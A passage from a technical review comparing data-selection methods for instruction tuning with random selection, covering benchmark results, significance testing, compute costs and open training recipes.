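- ZIP, which looks for a set of texts that compresses poorly, because repetitive text compresses well

Each method selected 10,000 examples from OpenHermes and 10,000 from the English part of WildChat, which has over 440,000 conversations. Xia and colleagues tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B on every selection and on five random draws of the same size. The table gives the average of six scores, none of which come from a judge: GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU, IFEval (strict and loose) and HumanEval.

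| Selection | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat | Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | Llama3-8B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 57.04–59.26 | 58.52–59.55 | 51.64–54.01 | 52.79–54.35 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 53.81 | 50.79 | 53.52 |
| IFD | 55.13 | 57.43 | 48.69 | 53.08 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 58.72 | 51.79 | 51.15 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.02 | 60.39 | 47.59 | 54.10 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.58 | 59.70 | 53.45 | 52.06 |
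| ZIP | 58.76 | 60.50 | 52.89 | 54.59 |
| Longest within clusters | 58.20 | 58.58 | 56.23 | 55.51 |
| Full pool | 59.73 | 61.65 | 57.17 | 54.58 |

The random draws differ by up to 2.4 points, so comparing a method with only one of them can be misleading. With Qwen2-7B on OpenHermes, ZIP is 1.7 points above the worst draw and half a point below the best.

Only nine of the six methods' 24 results fall within the range of the five random draws, although Xia and colleagues write that most do. Ten fall below all five draws and five fall above. If the methods were no different from random selection, each result would have a one-in-six chance of beating all five draws and the same chance of losing to all five, which would give about four of each. The methods therefore beat all five draws about as often as expected by chance, but lose to all five more often.

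LESS, IFD and cross-entropy account for eight of the ten losses. IFD and cross-entropy have the problems with length described earlier. LESS is designed to select data for a particular task, but Xia and colleagues had no single task in mind, so they gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target. Its poor results may be weak evidence of how well it works with a real target.

### What the significance tests can detect

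Xia and colleagues also ran a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, for each method, model and pool. The p-values ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, all well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

However, the test had almost no chance of favouring any method. Ranking a method's six scores and their average against the 35 corresponding numbers from the random draws reproduces at least three of the published p-values. In such a ranking, the gap between easy and hard benchmarks outweighs any difference between methods. A method that narrowly beat every random draw on every benchmark would still get a p-value of about 0.24.

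Ranking only the averages can't show significance at the 0.05 level with one run of a method and five random draws, because the smallest possible p-value is one in six, or about 0.17. It would take 19 random draws to reach 0.05.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a formula for the number of runs *n* that each method needs. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ, detecting a difference of Δ requires

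$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The five random draws for Qwen2-7B on OpenHermes have a standard deviation of 0.80. With that much variation, a 90% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% significance level would take about 14 runs per method (the two *z* values add up to 3.24).

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found much more noise when they tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the random seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In another experiment, they selected 15,607 reasoning traces for structure, favouring signs of backtracking and checking. They had predicted that these would beat the same number of random traces by more than two points, but the selected traces scored 69.5 and the random ones 69.0. They conclude that data selection does nothing. However, with this much noise, one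 run of each can't rule out a benefit of several points.

### Variety and length within clusters

DiverseEvol and ZIP, the two methods designed to select varied examples, did better overall than the four that score examples one at a time. To see whether variety was the reason, Xia and colleagues sorted OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and used each of the other four methods to pick the highest-scoring examples from every cluster.

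Clustering helped cross-entropy most, raising its average from 54.0 to 57.2 with Qwen2-7B and from 47.6 to 52.5 with Llama3-8B. The Qwen gain comes entirely from GSM8K, where the score rose from 55.0 to 81.1. Perhaps the original selection contained few mathematics problems and clustering restored them. For the other three methods, clustering made little difference or gave mixed results. Even with clustering, none of the four methods beat the average random draw with either model.

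Xia and colleagues also selected the longest examples within each cluster, in proportion to the cluster's size, which gives variety as well as length. With Llama3-8B, this method beat every random draw on both pools, and on WildChat it also beat training on the full pool. With Qwen2-7B, it scored within the range of the random draws, near the bottom of that range on WildChat. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts, though this comparison covers only two models.

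The pattern changed at a budget of 50,000. The rule beat all five random draws with Qwen2-7B on OpenHermes (59.35 against a best draw of 59.09) and with Llama3-8B on WildChat (55.13 against 54.40), and was inside the random range in the other two settings. Across both budgets, it beat every draw in four of eight comparisons and never fell below the random range, which none of the six methods matched. But the study has no control that draws at random within the clusters, so it can't show how much of this is due to length.

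### Rankings that change with the budget and the pool

Diddee and Ippolito tested selection methods that people had claimed work on small pools. They ran AlpaGasus-style grading, IFD, DEITA and the longest-answer rule on Alpaca, Dolly, Evol-Instruct and FLAN, then tuned LLaMA-7B on the selections. They covered more than 60 configurations, with budgets of up to 10,000 examples and four sets of tests.

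The AlpacaEval tests compared each tuned model directly with models trained on random subsets, using three random seeds and a length-controlled win rate. Only DEITA beat random selection consistently, and it lost nearly 15% of its advantage when the budget rose from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. On Dolly, IFD was the best of the four methods at the smaller budget and the worst at the larger one, so a developer who chose a method with 5,000 examples and then scaled up would have chosen the wrong one.

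Some of these reversals are probably noise. Diddee and Ippolito used only 300 AlpacaEval prompts to save money, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of nearly six points either way. Dolly has only 15,000 examples, so any two subsets of 10,000 share at least half their examples, which leaves the methods little room to differ.

How well random selection did depended on the test as much as on the budget. It came last on MMLU for every pool, but all the models scored only about 33% to 37%, and guessing would score 25%. It was competitive on average across a wider set of mostly multiple-choice tests. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the answer that follows an instruction, models trained on the full pool beat those trained on any subset, random or selected.

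The weak correlation between AlpacaEval and IFEval results also depended on the budget. At 10,000 examples, it was almost negative. Success on one test is therefore poor evidence that a method will beat random selection on the other.

Diddee and Ippolito also tried a "strict random" baseline. They removed every example that any of the four methods had selected at a budget of 10,000 and sampled from the remainder. In most configurations, these subsets did worse than all the others, including ordinary random samples. So the methods do pick out useful data, but an ordinary random sample also contains some of it. Length may explain part of this result, since removing the longest answers leaves a pool of shorter ones.

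### Coverage

Random selection might do well because it represents all parts of the pool. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested this idea. They tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and everyday situations, keeping between 1% and 75% of each set. They compared random samples with the hardest examples according to five scores:

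- perplexity
- the model's confidence in the right answer, averaged over several passes of training
- how much that confidence varies between passes
- how much the gradients vary during training
- how much the question helps a model predict the answer, which resembles IFD but involves tuning two models

Random selection was competitive at every budget and often the best. The most effective difficulty score depended on the dataset.

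To measure coverage, Pandia and colleagues sorted the pool into clusters using the model's embeddings. Let *P(j)* be the share of the pool in cluster *j*, *Q(j)* the share of the selected set in that cluster, and *M* the average of *P* and *Q*. They measured the difference between the pool and the selected set with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P(j)\log\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q(j)\log\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}$$

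Lower divergence means better coverage. If a pool splits evenly between two clusters, a subset that splits 60 to 40 has a divergence of about 0.005, and a subset drawn entirely from one cluster has a divergence of about 0.22.

Random samples had the lowest divergence in every case. Across the three datasets and two models, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets with better coverage tended to give more accurate models. These correlations overstate the importance of coverage because they combine all the budgets. A subset with 75% of the pool will resemble the pool more closely than one with 1%, and it will probably train a better model anyway.

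Pandia and colleagues tested coverage more directly by selecting for it alone. They made as many clusters as there were examples to keep, then drew one example at random from each. This did about as well as random selection on the three question sets, as expected if random samples already cover them well. Choosing the highest-perplexity example from each cluster did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

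These are narrow tasks with short answers, and the researchers scored only the first token of each response. On a multiple-choice question, high perplexity may simply mean the answer key is wrong. The results therefore may not apply to training an assistant to write long answers.

Pandia and colleagues also tested 50,000 varied examples from the Tulu 3 data. Selecting for coverage beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons and tied in one, perhaps because a small random sample is less likely to represent so many subjects evenly. Selecting for difficulty could do much worse than random selection. With 500 examples, a model trained on the highest-perplexity examples scored 11.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, while one trained on a random sample scored 47.4. The gap had nearly closed at 2,500 examples, so the low score may have been due to answer format.

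### Where random selection loses

Several recent papers report that random selection does clearly worse than their own method. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, score each example by checking whether a similar example helps the model answer it. They find the most similar instruction in the pool and put it in the prompt with its answer, as a demonstration *C*. They then compute the Model Instruction Weakness Value (MIWV):

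$$\mathrm{MIWV}(x, y) = L(y \mid x, C) - L(y \mid x)$$

A high value means the demonstration made the answer no easier to predict, or made it harder. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is weak at this kind of instruction and should train on it.

The MIWV study tuned LLaMA-7B on 1%, 5%, 10% and 15% of Alpaca. With GPT-4 as the judge, models tuned on random subsets lost to the model tuned on the full pool at every size. The model tuned on the 520 examples with the highest MIWV beat the full-pool model, with 448 wins, 285 ties and 297 losses.

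The judge's prompt includes level of detail among its criteria, and this comparison does not control for length. Length may well have helped, since the low-ranked examples that Jiang and colleagues print have answers such as "Yes", "True" and "Basketball", while most of the high-ranked ones have paragraph-long answers. The formula would tend to produce this difference, because a demonstration with a one-word answer shows the model that one word is enough. That greatly reduces its loss on another one-word answer and gives that example a low MIWV.

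The score can also rank incorrect answers highly. One high-ranked example asks for a list of fruits without the letter "a" in their names, but the answer keeps "banana". Training on the selected data gave better results than training on the full pool on four tests with answer keys, but Jiang and colleagues report no results for random subsets on those tests.

*Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Alpaca and its GPT-4 version. Training on random subsets, especially small ones, often gave worse results than training on the full pool, and a gradient-based method consistently outperformed random selection.

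The best evidence against random selection comes from Li and colleagues, because they used tests with answer keys and averaged every result over five runs. Their method, Answer Divergence-Guided Selection (ADG), has the model answer each instruction five times with high randomness. It favours instructions whose answers are far apart and differ in several ways, and selects within clusters to keep variety. With 10,000 examples, ADG beat random selection on all three pools, by 3.7 to 6.5 points with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and by 2.3 to 2.9 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Superfiltering, the version of IFD that uses a small scorer, also beat random selection in all six settings.

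ADG is sensitive to its settings, though. On Alpaca with GPT-4's answers, LLaMA3 scored 50.9 when trained on data ADG selected with the chosen settings, and 46.1 when trained on random data. Doubling the number of clusters reduced ADG's score to 45.9, and sampling the answers with more randomness reduced it to 42.9. If Li and colleagues chose the settings from these results, ADG's lead on this pool comes partly from tuning. That wouldn't explain its leads on the other pools or the success of Superfiltering, which ran with its default settings.

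### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is clearest for IFD. It beat random selection in five of the six settings tested by Li and colleagues, but scored below all five random draws in three of the four settings tested by Xia and colleagues. Both studies selected 10,000 examples and used mostly tests scored against an answer key.

One difference is pool size. Selecting 10,000 examples keeps 10% to 19% of Li and colleagues' pools, but only about 1% of OpenHermes. The top 1% contains the most extreme scores, where a distortion such as the effect of length is likely to be strongest. A large pool also mixes many sources, and a ranking can leave some of them out. The starting models could also be a cause, since Li and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and Xia and colleagues used base models.

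How much a selection method can improve on random sampling also depends on the pool. On Pandia and colleagues' question sets, accuracy levelled off by the time they kept half the data. With that much redundancy, a random sample misses little, so a clever method has little to gain. Alpaca, by contrast, has many very short answers. A random sample contains them in the same proportion, so almost any method that avoids them should do better, particularly if the judge scores detailed answers higher.

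Random selection should also do well when the pool resembles the test data. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) selects examples to suit a target, and its advantage over random selection was small when the pool and the target came from the same dataset.

Stronger models may leave less room for selection to help, which would fit ADG's smaller leads with Qwen2.5. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation for a similar result in preference training, where choosing the examples the model was most uncertain about barely improved on random choice.

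Li and colleagues' results are better evidence about a method than Xia and colleagues' because they are averaged over five runs, while Xia and colleagues' tables report a single run per method. Xia and colleagues did, however, take more care than most to show how much results vary under random selection.

Finally, a comparison depends on how well each side is tuned. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method, while the baselines usually run with default settings. Replications can instead put the method at a disadvantage. Xia and colleagues had to simplify DiverseEvol to fit a million examples in memory, and they suspect that this slightly reduced its performance. Training with less compute doesn't reliably predict the results of full fine-tuning either. When Diddee and Ippolito repeated their experiments with LoRA, the IFEval results showed no clear relationship to the full fine-tuning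 results.

Even training every method at the same learning rate can favour one of them. *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (2026) shows this for on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's feedback on its own text. When the loss covered only a 5% subset, selected or random, the result depended on the learning rate, and the comparison between a selection method and random choice came out differently depending on the rate both used. It would be fairer to choose a rate for each method on held-out questions, but this requires several more training runs per method.

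## What selection costs and where elaborate methods win

Most of the methods described so far select data without using any information about the tuned model's intended task. In targeted selection, the developer supplies sample questions and answers from that task, sometimes fewer than ten, and the method searches the pool for examples that should help with them. Elaborate methods have some of their best results here, but they also need the most compute, because a model has to process the whole pool before training can start.

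### Comparing gradients: LESS

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training on an example *z* moves the weights against its gradient. With weights θ and learning rate η, one step of plain gradient descent changes the loss on a sample question *q* by approximately

$$\ell(q;\theta_{t+1}) - \ell(q;\theta_t) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta_t),\, \nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)\rangle$$

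Training on *z* lowers the loss on *q* if the two gradients point in similar directions, leaves it unchanged if they are at right angles, and raises it if they point in opposite directions.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, turned this approximation into a selection method. (Mengzhou Xia led this work; Tingyu Xia led the study of random selection.) It works as follows:

1. A copy of the model trains on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, using LoRA. The procedure saves the model after each pass.
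2. For every example in the pool, each saved model computes the weight update that the example would cause. LESS uses the update rule of Adam, the optimiser that developers normally use for SFT, instead of the raw gradient.
3. A random projection compresses each update to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between updates.
4. The sample questions go through the same process with their ordinary gradients, averaged within each subtask (one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, for example).
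5. The score of an example for a subtask is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, weighted by the learning rate and added up over the four saved models.
6. Each example keeps its highest score on any subtask, and the top 5% of the pool becomes the training set.

Answer length also biases gradient-based selection. An example's gradient is averaged over its tokens and tends to be larger for short answers. Selecting examples by the dot product of gradients therefore heavily favours short ones and produces a worse model. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the gradients, which removes most of this bias.

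Mengzhou Xia and colleagues used LESS to select 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples drawn from datasets including FLAN and Dolly. Llama-2-7B trained on the selected examples scored 50.2 on MMLU, 41.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and 56.2 on TyDiQA, which asks questions in nine languages about a given passage. When trained on random samples of the same size, it scored 46.5, 38.9 and 52.7. The paper reports a gain of 2 to 5 points across three base models, but the gains in its results range from 0.6 to 3.7 when the same model is used for selection and training. Training on the selected 5% also beat training on the full pool in five of the nine comparisons.

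LESS depends on the brief training in its first step. It averaged 49.3 over the three tests with that training, but 46.2 with gradients from the untouched base model, about the same as the 46.0 of a random sample.

One example suggests that gradients help select data by task rather than by language. For a Bengali question from TyDiQA, two methods that need less compute selected other Bengali text, such as hate-speech classification. LESS, which uses gradients, selected an English example that also requires answering a question from a passage.

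### Comparing representations: RDS+

RDS+, from Ivison and colleagues, needs only a forward pass and no extra training. As a model reads a text, it computes a vector for each token at every layer. RDS+ takes the last layer's vectors *h* and averages them over the whole example, instruction and answer together:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

In a four-token text, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because these models process text from left to right, so a token's vector reflects only the text up to that point.

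RDS+ computes the cosine similarity between every example in the pool and every sample question. It then cycles through the sample questions, selecting for each the most similar example not yet selected, until the budget is full. GSM8K has eight sample questions, so a budget of 10,000 examples allows 1,250 for each question.

When one training set must serve several tasks, an example's score for each task is its highest similarity to any of that task's questions, and the method selects high-scoring examples for each task in turn. Ivison and colleagues also tried averaging the scores across tasks and keeping the top-scoring examples. That lowered the overall result from 50.9 to 47.9, because similarities to GSM8K are generally higher than similarities to AlpacaEval, so mathematics crowded out open-ended requests.

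An earlier version of this idea, which used only the last token's vector, lost to random selection on all three tests when Mengzhou Xia and colleagues included it as a baseline. Ivison and colleagues found that the weighted average adds only a point over the last token alone, so it can't be the whole reason for the improvement, and the round-robin may matter more.

### Scoring and training under one budget

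By a common estimate, a forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and training takes 6. Suppose a developer has a million examples of 500 tokens each and wants to tune a 7-billion-parameter model on the best 10,000. Scoring the pool with one forward pass takes 2 × 7 billion × 500 million, or about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training on the selected examples for two epochs takes 6 × 7 billion × 10 million, or about 4 × 10¹⁷.

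Scoring therefore uses about 17 times as much compute as training. With the same total compute, the developer could have trained on about 177,000 random examples. With LESS, computing gradients at just three saved models would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, 150 times as many as training.

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, asked which method gives the best model when both costs come out of one compute budget *K*:

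$$C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_{\text{score}}(x) \le K$$

The sum covers the whole pool *D*, so scoring costs the same however small the selected set *S* is.

They tuned more than 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on data from a pool of about 96 million tokens and tested them on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval. Besides random selection, they used four methods. BM25 is a search-engine formula that compares words and runs on an ordinary processor, and "Embed" compares vectors from a 220-million-parameter model. Perplexity and LESS both use a 7-billion-parameter model. The table compares their estimates of the compute needed for scoring with the compute needed to train once on the entire pool.

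| Method | Operations for scoring | Share of one training pass, 7B model | Share of one training pass, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10⁸ | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Embed | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 34% | 3% |
| LESS | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 184% | 17% |

For a 7-billion-parameter model, using LESS takes nearly twice as much compute as training on all the data once. BM25 and Embed gave the best results for the compute at that size, and methods that need little compute generally stayed ahead at 13 billion parameters. When the trained model had 70 billion parameters and the scorer still had 7 billion, perplexity and LESS moved ahead once the selected set exceeded 5% of the pool.

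Yin and Rush fitted curves to the smaller models' results and estimate that selecting data by perplexity is worth the compute when the trained model is about 5 times the size of the scoring model, and selecting by gradients when it is about 10 times the size. These ratios are extrapolations, though the 70-billion-parameter runs fit them. They are also based on one pass over the data. Most SFT runs make more, which increases training compute and makes scoring a smaller share of the total.

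Reuse lowers the compute LESS needs per task, because it can store its compressed gradients and compare them with a new task's questions in under a minute. For MMLU with a 7-billion-parameter model, Yin and Rush estimate that LESS matches the best low-compute methods when 10 tasks share the scoring compute, and beats them at 20. If scoring took no compute, LESS would be the best of the methods they tested.

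The fitted curves are based on the assumption that every method reaches the same score once it has used the whole pool, so selection can only save compute. This favours methods that need little compute to select data. But Mengzhou Xia and colleagues sometimes got a better model from 5% of the pool than from all of it. In those cases the full pool contained examples that hurt the target task, and a developer who cares about the final score might reasonably spend extra compute to remove them.

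### Selecting from 5.8 million examples

Scoring takes more compute as the pool grows, so evidence that elaborate selection helps matters most for large pools. Ivison and colleagues repeated their 200,000-example comparison with the full pool of 5.8 million, again selecting 10,000 examples to tune Llama-2-7B. They didn't run LESS on the larger pool because it required too much compute. "Balanced" random selection draws equally from each source dataset. The averages cover seven tests, and the last two columns use the smaller pool.

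| Method | Average, 200,000 pool | Average, 5.8 million pool | AlpacaEval | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 42.3 | 88.2 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | 37.9 | 84.7 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 33.2 | 80.6 |
| Random, unbalanced | 40.9 | 40.7 | 18.4 | 83.5 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 12.9 | 81.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 45.9 | 57.9 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 4.3 | 77.6 |

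RDS+ gains four points from the larger pool, presumably because the pool contains closer matches to the sample questions. The perplexity rules and IFD get worse, probably because the pool also contains more odd examples with extreme scores.

The 9.4-point lead over balanced random selection is large for this field, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from AlpacaEval and GSM8K. The lead over LESS on the smaller pool is weaker evidence, because most of it comes from a programming test with 148 problems and every method except random selection was run only once.

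Ivison and colleagues attribute IFD's contrasting results on AlpacaEval and SQuAD to the sources of its examples. IFD seems to favour ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and AlpacaEval rewards training on that kind of text. (Their sentence pairs IFD with FLAN, but the explanation only makes sense if IFD is paired with ShareGPT.) SQuAD scores word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model trained to answer in chatty paragraphs loses points even when it is right. With 326,000 examples selected from the full pool, IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval but only 17.0 on SQuAD.

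RDS+ also selects data using sample questions from the tests that produce the scores, which IFD, random selection and a length rule don't use. In this comparison it builds a separate training set for each test, so the 50.5 is an average over seven specialised models.

Ivison and colleagues partly addressed this by selecting a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests. RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 49.5 for the Tulu 2 developers' hand-built mixture, 47.5 for balanced random selection and 44.5 for unbalanced random selection. They then replaced the sample questions with prompts unrelated to most of the tests. With WildChat prompts the average fell to 47.8, about level with balanced random selection, but with Arena-Hard prompts it was 50.4.

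On a newer pool, RDS+ did worse than balanced random selection when it used Arena-Hard prompts to choose the data. Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples from the Tulu 3 sources to tune Llama-3.1-8B. With sample questions from the tests, RDS+ averaged 76.1, a little above balanced random selection (74.7) and the official mixture (73.3). With Arena-Hard prompts, it averaged 67.3. That run had the highest AlpacaEval score of all, 84.5, but its SQuAD score fell to 66.3, the same split that IFD produced. Both runs used the same method, so the difference came from the choice of sample questions.

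Ivison and colleagues estimate that RDS+ beats random selection at equal compute once it selects about 326,000 examples, or 6% of the pool. The true threshold may be lower, because their formula counts two forward passes per example for RDS+ and the method as described needs only one. When it selected more than a million examples, RDS+ also beat training on the whole pool.

A smaller scorer would cut the cost further. Eight trained models averaged 61.9 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the scorer, 63.0 with Llama-2-7B and 62.4 with Llama-2-70B. A 70-billion-parameter scorer therefore seems to be a waste of money.

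### Separating the representation from the selection rule

LESS and RDS+ represent examples differently, and the original LESS ranks examples by their best score, while RDS+ uses a round-robin. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (ICML 2026), Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues varied the representation and the selection method separately. They selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from the 200,000-example pool, tuned Llama-2-7B three times on each selection, and tested on five tasks.

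When every method used round-robin selection, gradients gave the best results on BIG-Bench Hard, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). RDS+ was best on GSM8K, and random selection was competitive on programming at larger budgets. When gradients were used throughout and the selection rule varied, round-robin did best at small budgets. The original LESS rule did worst on three of the five tasks, perhaps because close matches for a few sample questions filled most of the selected data.

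At larger budgets, the round-robin's advantage faded and methods based on optimal transport did better. These methods choose a set whose distribution resembles that of the sample questions, instead of picking nearest matches one at a time.

Nayak and colleagues also tested whether an example's distance from the sample questions predicts the loss on those questions after tuning. They sorted the pool into ten bands from nearest to farthest and tuned a model on 500 examples from each. When they measured distance with gradients, the loss rose steadily with distance. With RDS+ or a small embedding model, distance predicted the loss poorly, and the farthest band sometimes had the lowest loss.

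However, a lower loss did not guarantee a better score. In the nearest band, examples chosen by the embedding model beat those chosen by gradients on four of the five tests, despite a much higher loss. Choosing by gradients is a good way to lower the loss, as the formula predicts, but benchmarks measure something other than loss.

The benefit of targeting must shrink as the budget grows, because the closest matches run out and all methods select the same data once the budget covers the whole pool. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much better the ideal selection can be than a random sample of *B* examples. Its main term is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where *d* is the number of dimensions. LESS uses 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 examples to 10,000 reduces this term by only about 0.04%, which explains little of the much larger decline they measured. They note that the effective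 number of dimensions may be much lower.

The ranking of methods also depends on the data pool. When Nayak and colleagues switched to Dolci Instruct, a newer pool made for the Olmo 3 models, RDS+ and the embedding model matched or beat gradient-based selection, and no method was consistently best. Some newer base models gained nothing from tuning, whichever method selected the data.

Shu and colleagues found a similar limit on RDS+ with their pool of two million examples. When it selected 70,000 of them, it averaged 82.6, the same as random selection. They suspected that the vectors were highly redundant, and tested this by replacing every number in the pool's vectors with its sign, +1 or −1. This selected nearly the same examples, and the GSM8K score barely changed (87.7 against 87.6).

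Their remedy is whitening, a standard transformation that subtracts the average vector, then rescales the rest so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and vary equally. Without it, a few high-variance dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity. Whitened vectors gave an average of 84.0, ahead of random selection and of the full pool (83.3). Keeping the longest examples gave 74.2, mostly because scores collapsed on BIG-Bench Hard.

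These are averages of five runs, so the 1.4-point lead over random selection is fairly believable. But the paper describes the sample questions as inputs from the test set. If the final scores are based on the same questions, part of the lead comes from using them to select the data, although RDS+ also used them and gained nothing.

Another way to reduce the compute needed for selection is to learn the selection rule on a small part of the pool. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) trains a selector on 50,000 examples and a validation set for the target task, then applies it to a pool of 197,000. On GSM8K and programming, its selections beat random ones by an average of 4.9 points, those from LESS by 2.6 and those from RDS+ by 2.0.

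### Elaborate selection without a target

General assistants have no single target task, and untargeted methods have a poor record against random selection. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026), one of the strongest recent counterexamples, selected 50,000 of the 939,000 Tulu 3 examples without using any sample questions.

H-MSAE first turns each conversation into a vector with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes that vector using at most 64 of 16,384 features, which range from broad to specific. H-MSAE builds the training set one example at a time, favouring examples that have features the set still lacks and high marks from DEITA's quality scorer. It also divides the pool into 40 bands by length and gives larger quotas to the bands with longer examples.

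The table gives averages over six tests with answer keys and three that an LLM judge scores.

| Base model | Answer keys: H-MSAE | Random 50,000 | Full pool | Judge: H-MSAE | Random 50,000 | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.4 | 76.4 | 78.0 | 39.0 | 34.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.3 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 43.0 | 38.9 | 33.0 |
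| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 | 64.6 | 70.4 | 40.6 | 36.1 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 41.9 | 37.1 | 39.2 |

When judge-scored and answer-key tests count equally, H-MSAE beats random selection with all five models and beats the full pool with every model except Llama, where the full pool leads 53.6 to 51.8. Nearly all of its advantage over the full pool comes from the judge-scored tests. On answer-key tests, H-MSAE roughly matches the full pool with the Qwen models but falls far behind it with Llama, and it does slightly worse than random selection with Llama and Mistral. Its 4.5-point lead over random selection with Qwen3-8B is probably inflated, because that random run scored 66.7 on MMLU while every other selection scored about 78.

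Length seems to explain much of the judge's preference. With Qwen3-4B, Cui and colleagues also drew random samples that followed the same length quotas. The judge gave these 38.2, compared with 34.7 for an ordinary random sample and 40.1 for H-MSAE over three runs. So a random sample with more long conversations gets about two-thirds of the gain. It gets none of the gain on tests scored against answer keys, with 75.1 compared with 77.6 for H-MSAE, which suggests that covering more topics and filtering for quality help there.

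H-MSAE took 7 hours and 22 minutes on one GPU to choose its 50,000 examples. DEITA took about 11 and a half hours, and MIG, which has a model write topic tags for every example, took more than 36. Computing the quality scores took more than half of H-MSAE's time, and dropping them lowered the Qwen3-8B average from 61.6 to 60.5.

### What open recipes do

Like Tulu 3's, other open recipes choose data mainly by whole source. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, describes picking the best existing instruction datasets and adding synthetic ones, for a total of 939,104 prompts.

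*Olmo 3* (2025) gives more detail. Its reasoning model trains on about 2.3 million SFT examples, and the developers assembled them in four steps:

1. They collected prompts from open datasets and had stronger models write reasoning traces and answers. For some programming problems they generated up to 16 answers each and kept those that passed automatic tests.
2. They filtered out unfinished or highly repetitive traces, answers that broke checkable instructions, mentions of other developers' models, and irrelevant requests such as asking for an image.
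3. They tested the mixture by training on a base set of 100,000 examples, then on the same set plus up to 100,000 from one category at a time.
4. They removed examples that overlapped with the tests.

None of these steps ranks individual examples by gradient, embedding or perplexity. The trial runs in the third step serve the same purpose as a selection score, but they measure the result directly. Each run uses at most 200,000 examples, less than a tenth of the final mixture.

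The trials also showed trade-offs that a single score would hide. Adding synthetic prompts with precise instructions raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered the score on a programming test from 35.4 to 25.0. Almost every category of data improved the score on at least one test, so the developers kept some of each.

### When the scoring pays for itself

A clear target makes the most difference. Given as few as eight representative questions, LESS or RDS+ will usually find better data than a random draw, provided the pool contains relevant material and the model still has something to learn about the task. If the questions don't represent the real use, they can do worse than random selection, as RDS+ did with Arena-Hard prompts on the Tulu 3 pool.

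Whether that gain justifies the compute spent on selection depends on the share of the pool the developer keeps and the size of the scorer. If scoring takes one forward pass and a model of the same size trains for two passes over the selected data, scoring uses less compute than training only when the developer keeps more than a sixth of the pool. With a scorer a tenth the size, that threshold falls to a sixtieth. LESS with three saved models always uses more compute than training when the scorer and the trained model are the same size, but with a scorer a tenth the size, it uses less once the developer keeps more than 15% of the pool. Nayak and colleagues report that LESS can select useful data with a scorer of only 135 million parameters, which greatly reduces the compute needed for gradients.

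Targeting improves results most when the selected set is small, which is also when scoring accounts for most of the compute. A company that tunes many specialised models from one pool could spread that compute across them by reusing the scores. Scoring can also be worthwhile when the full pool contains data that makes the model worse at the target task, because no amount of extra training on the full pool would give the same result.

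The case for elaborate selection is weaker for a general assistant. Drawing equally from each source takes no extra compute and raised the average score on the Tulu 2 pool by three points, about half the gain from RDS+, which used sample questions from the tests. On the Tulu 3 pool it made no difference overall, so even this step is worth checking with a small trial run.

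## What LLM judges reward

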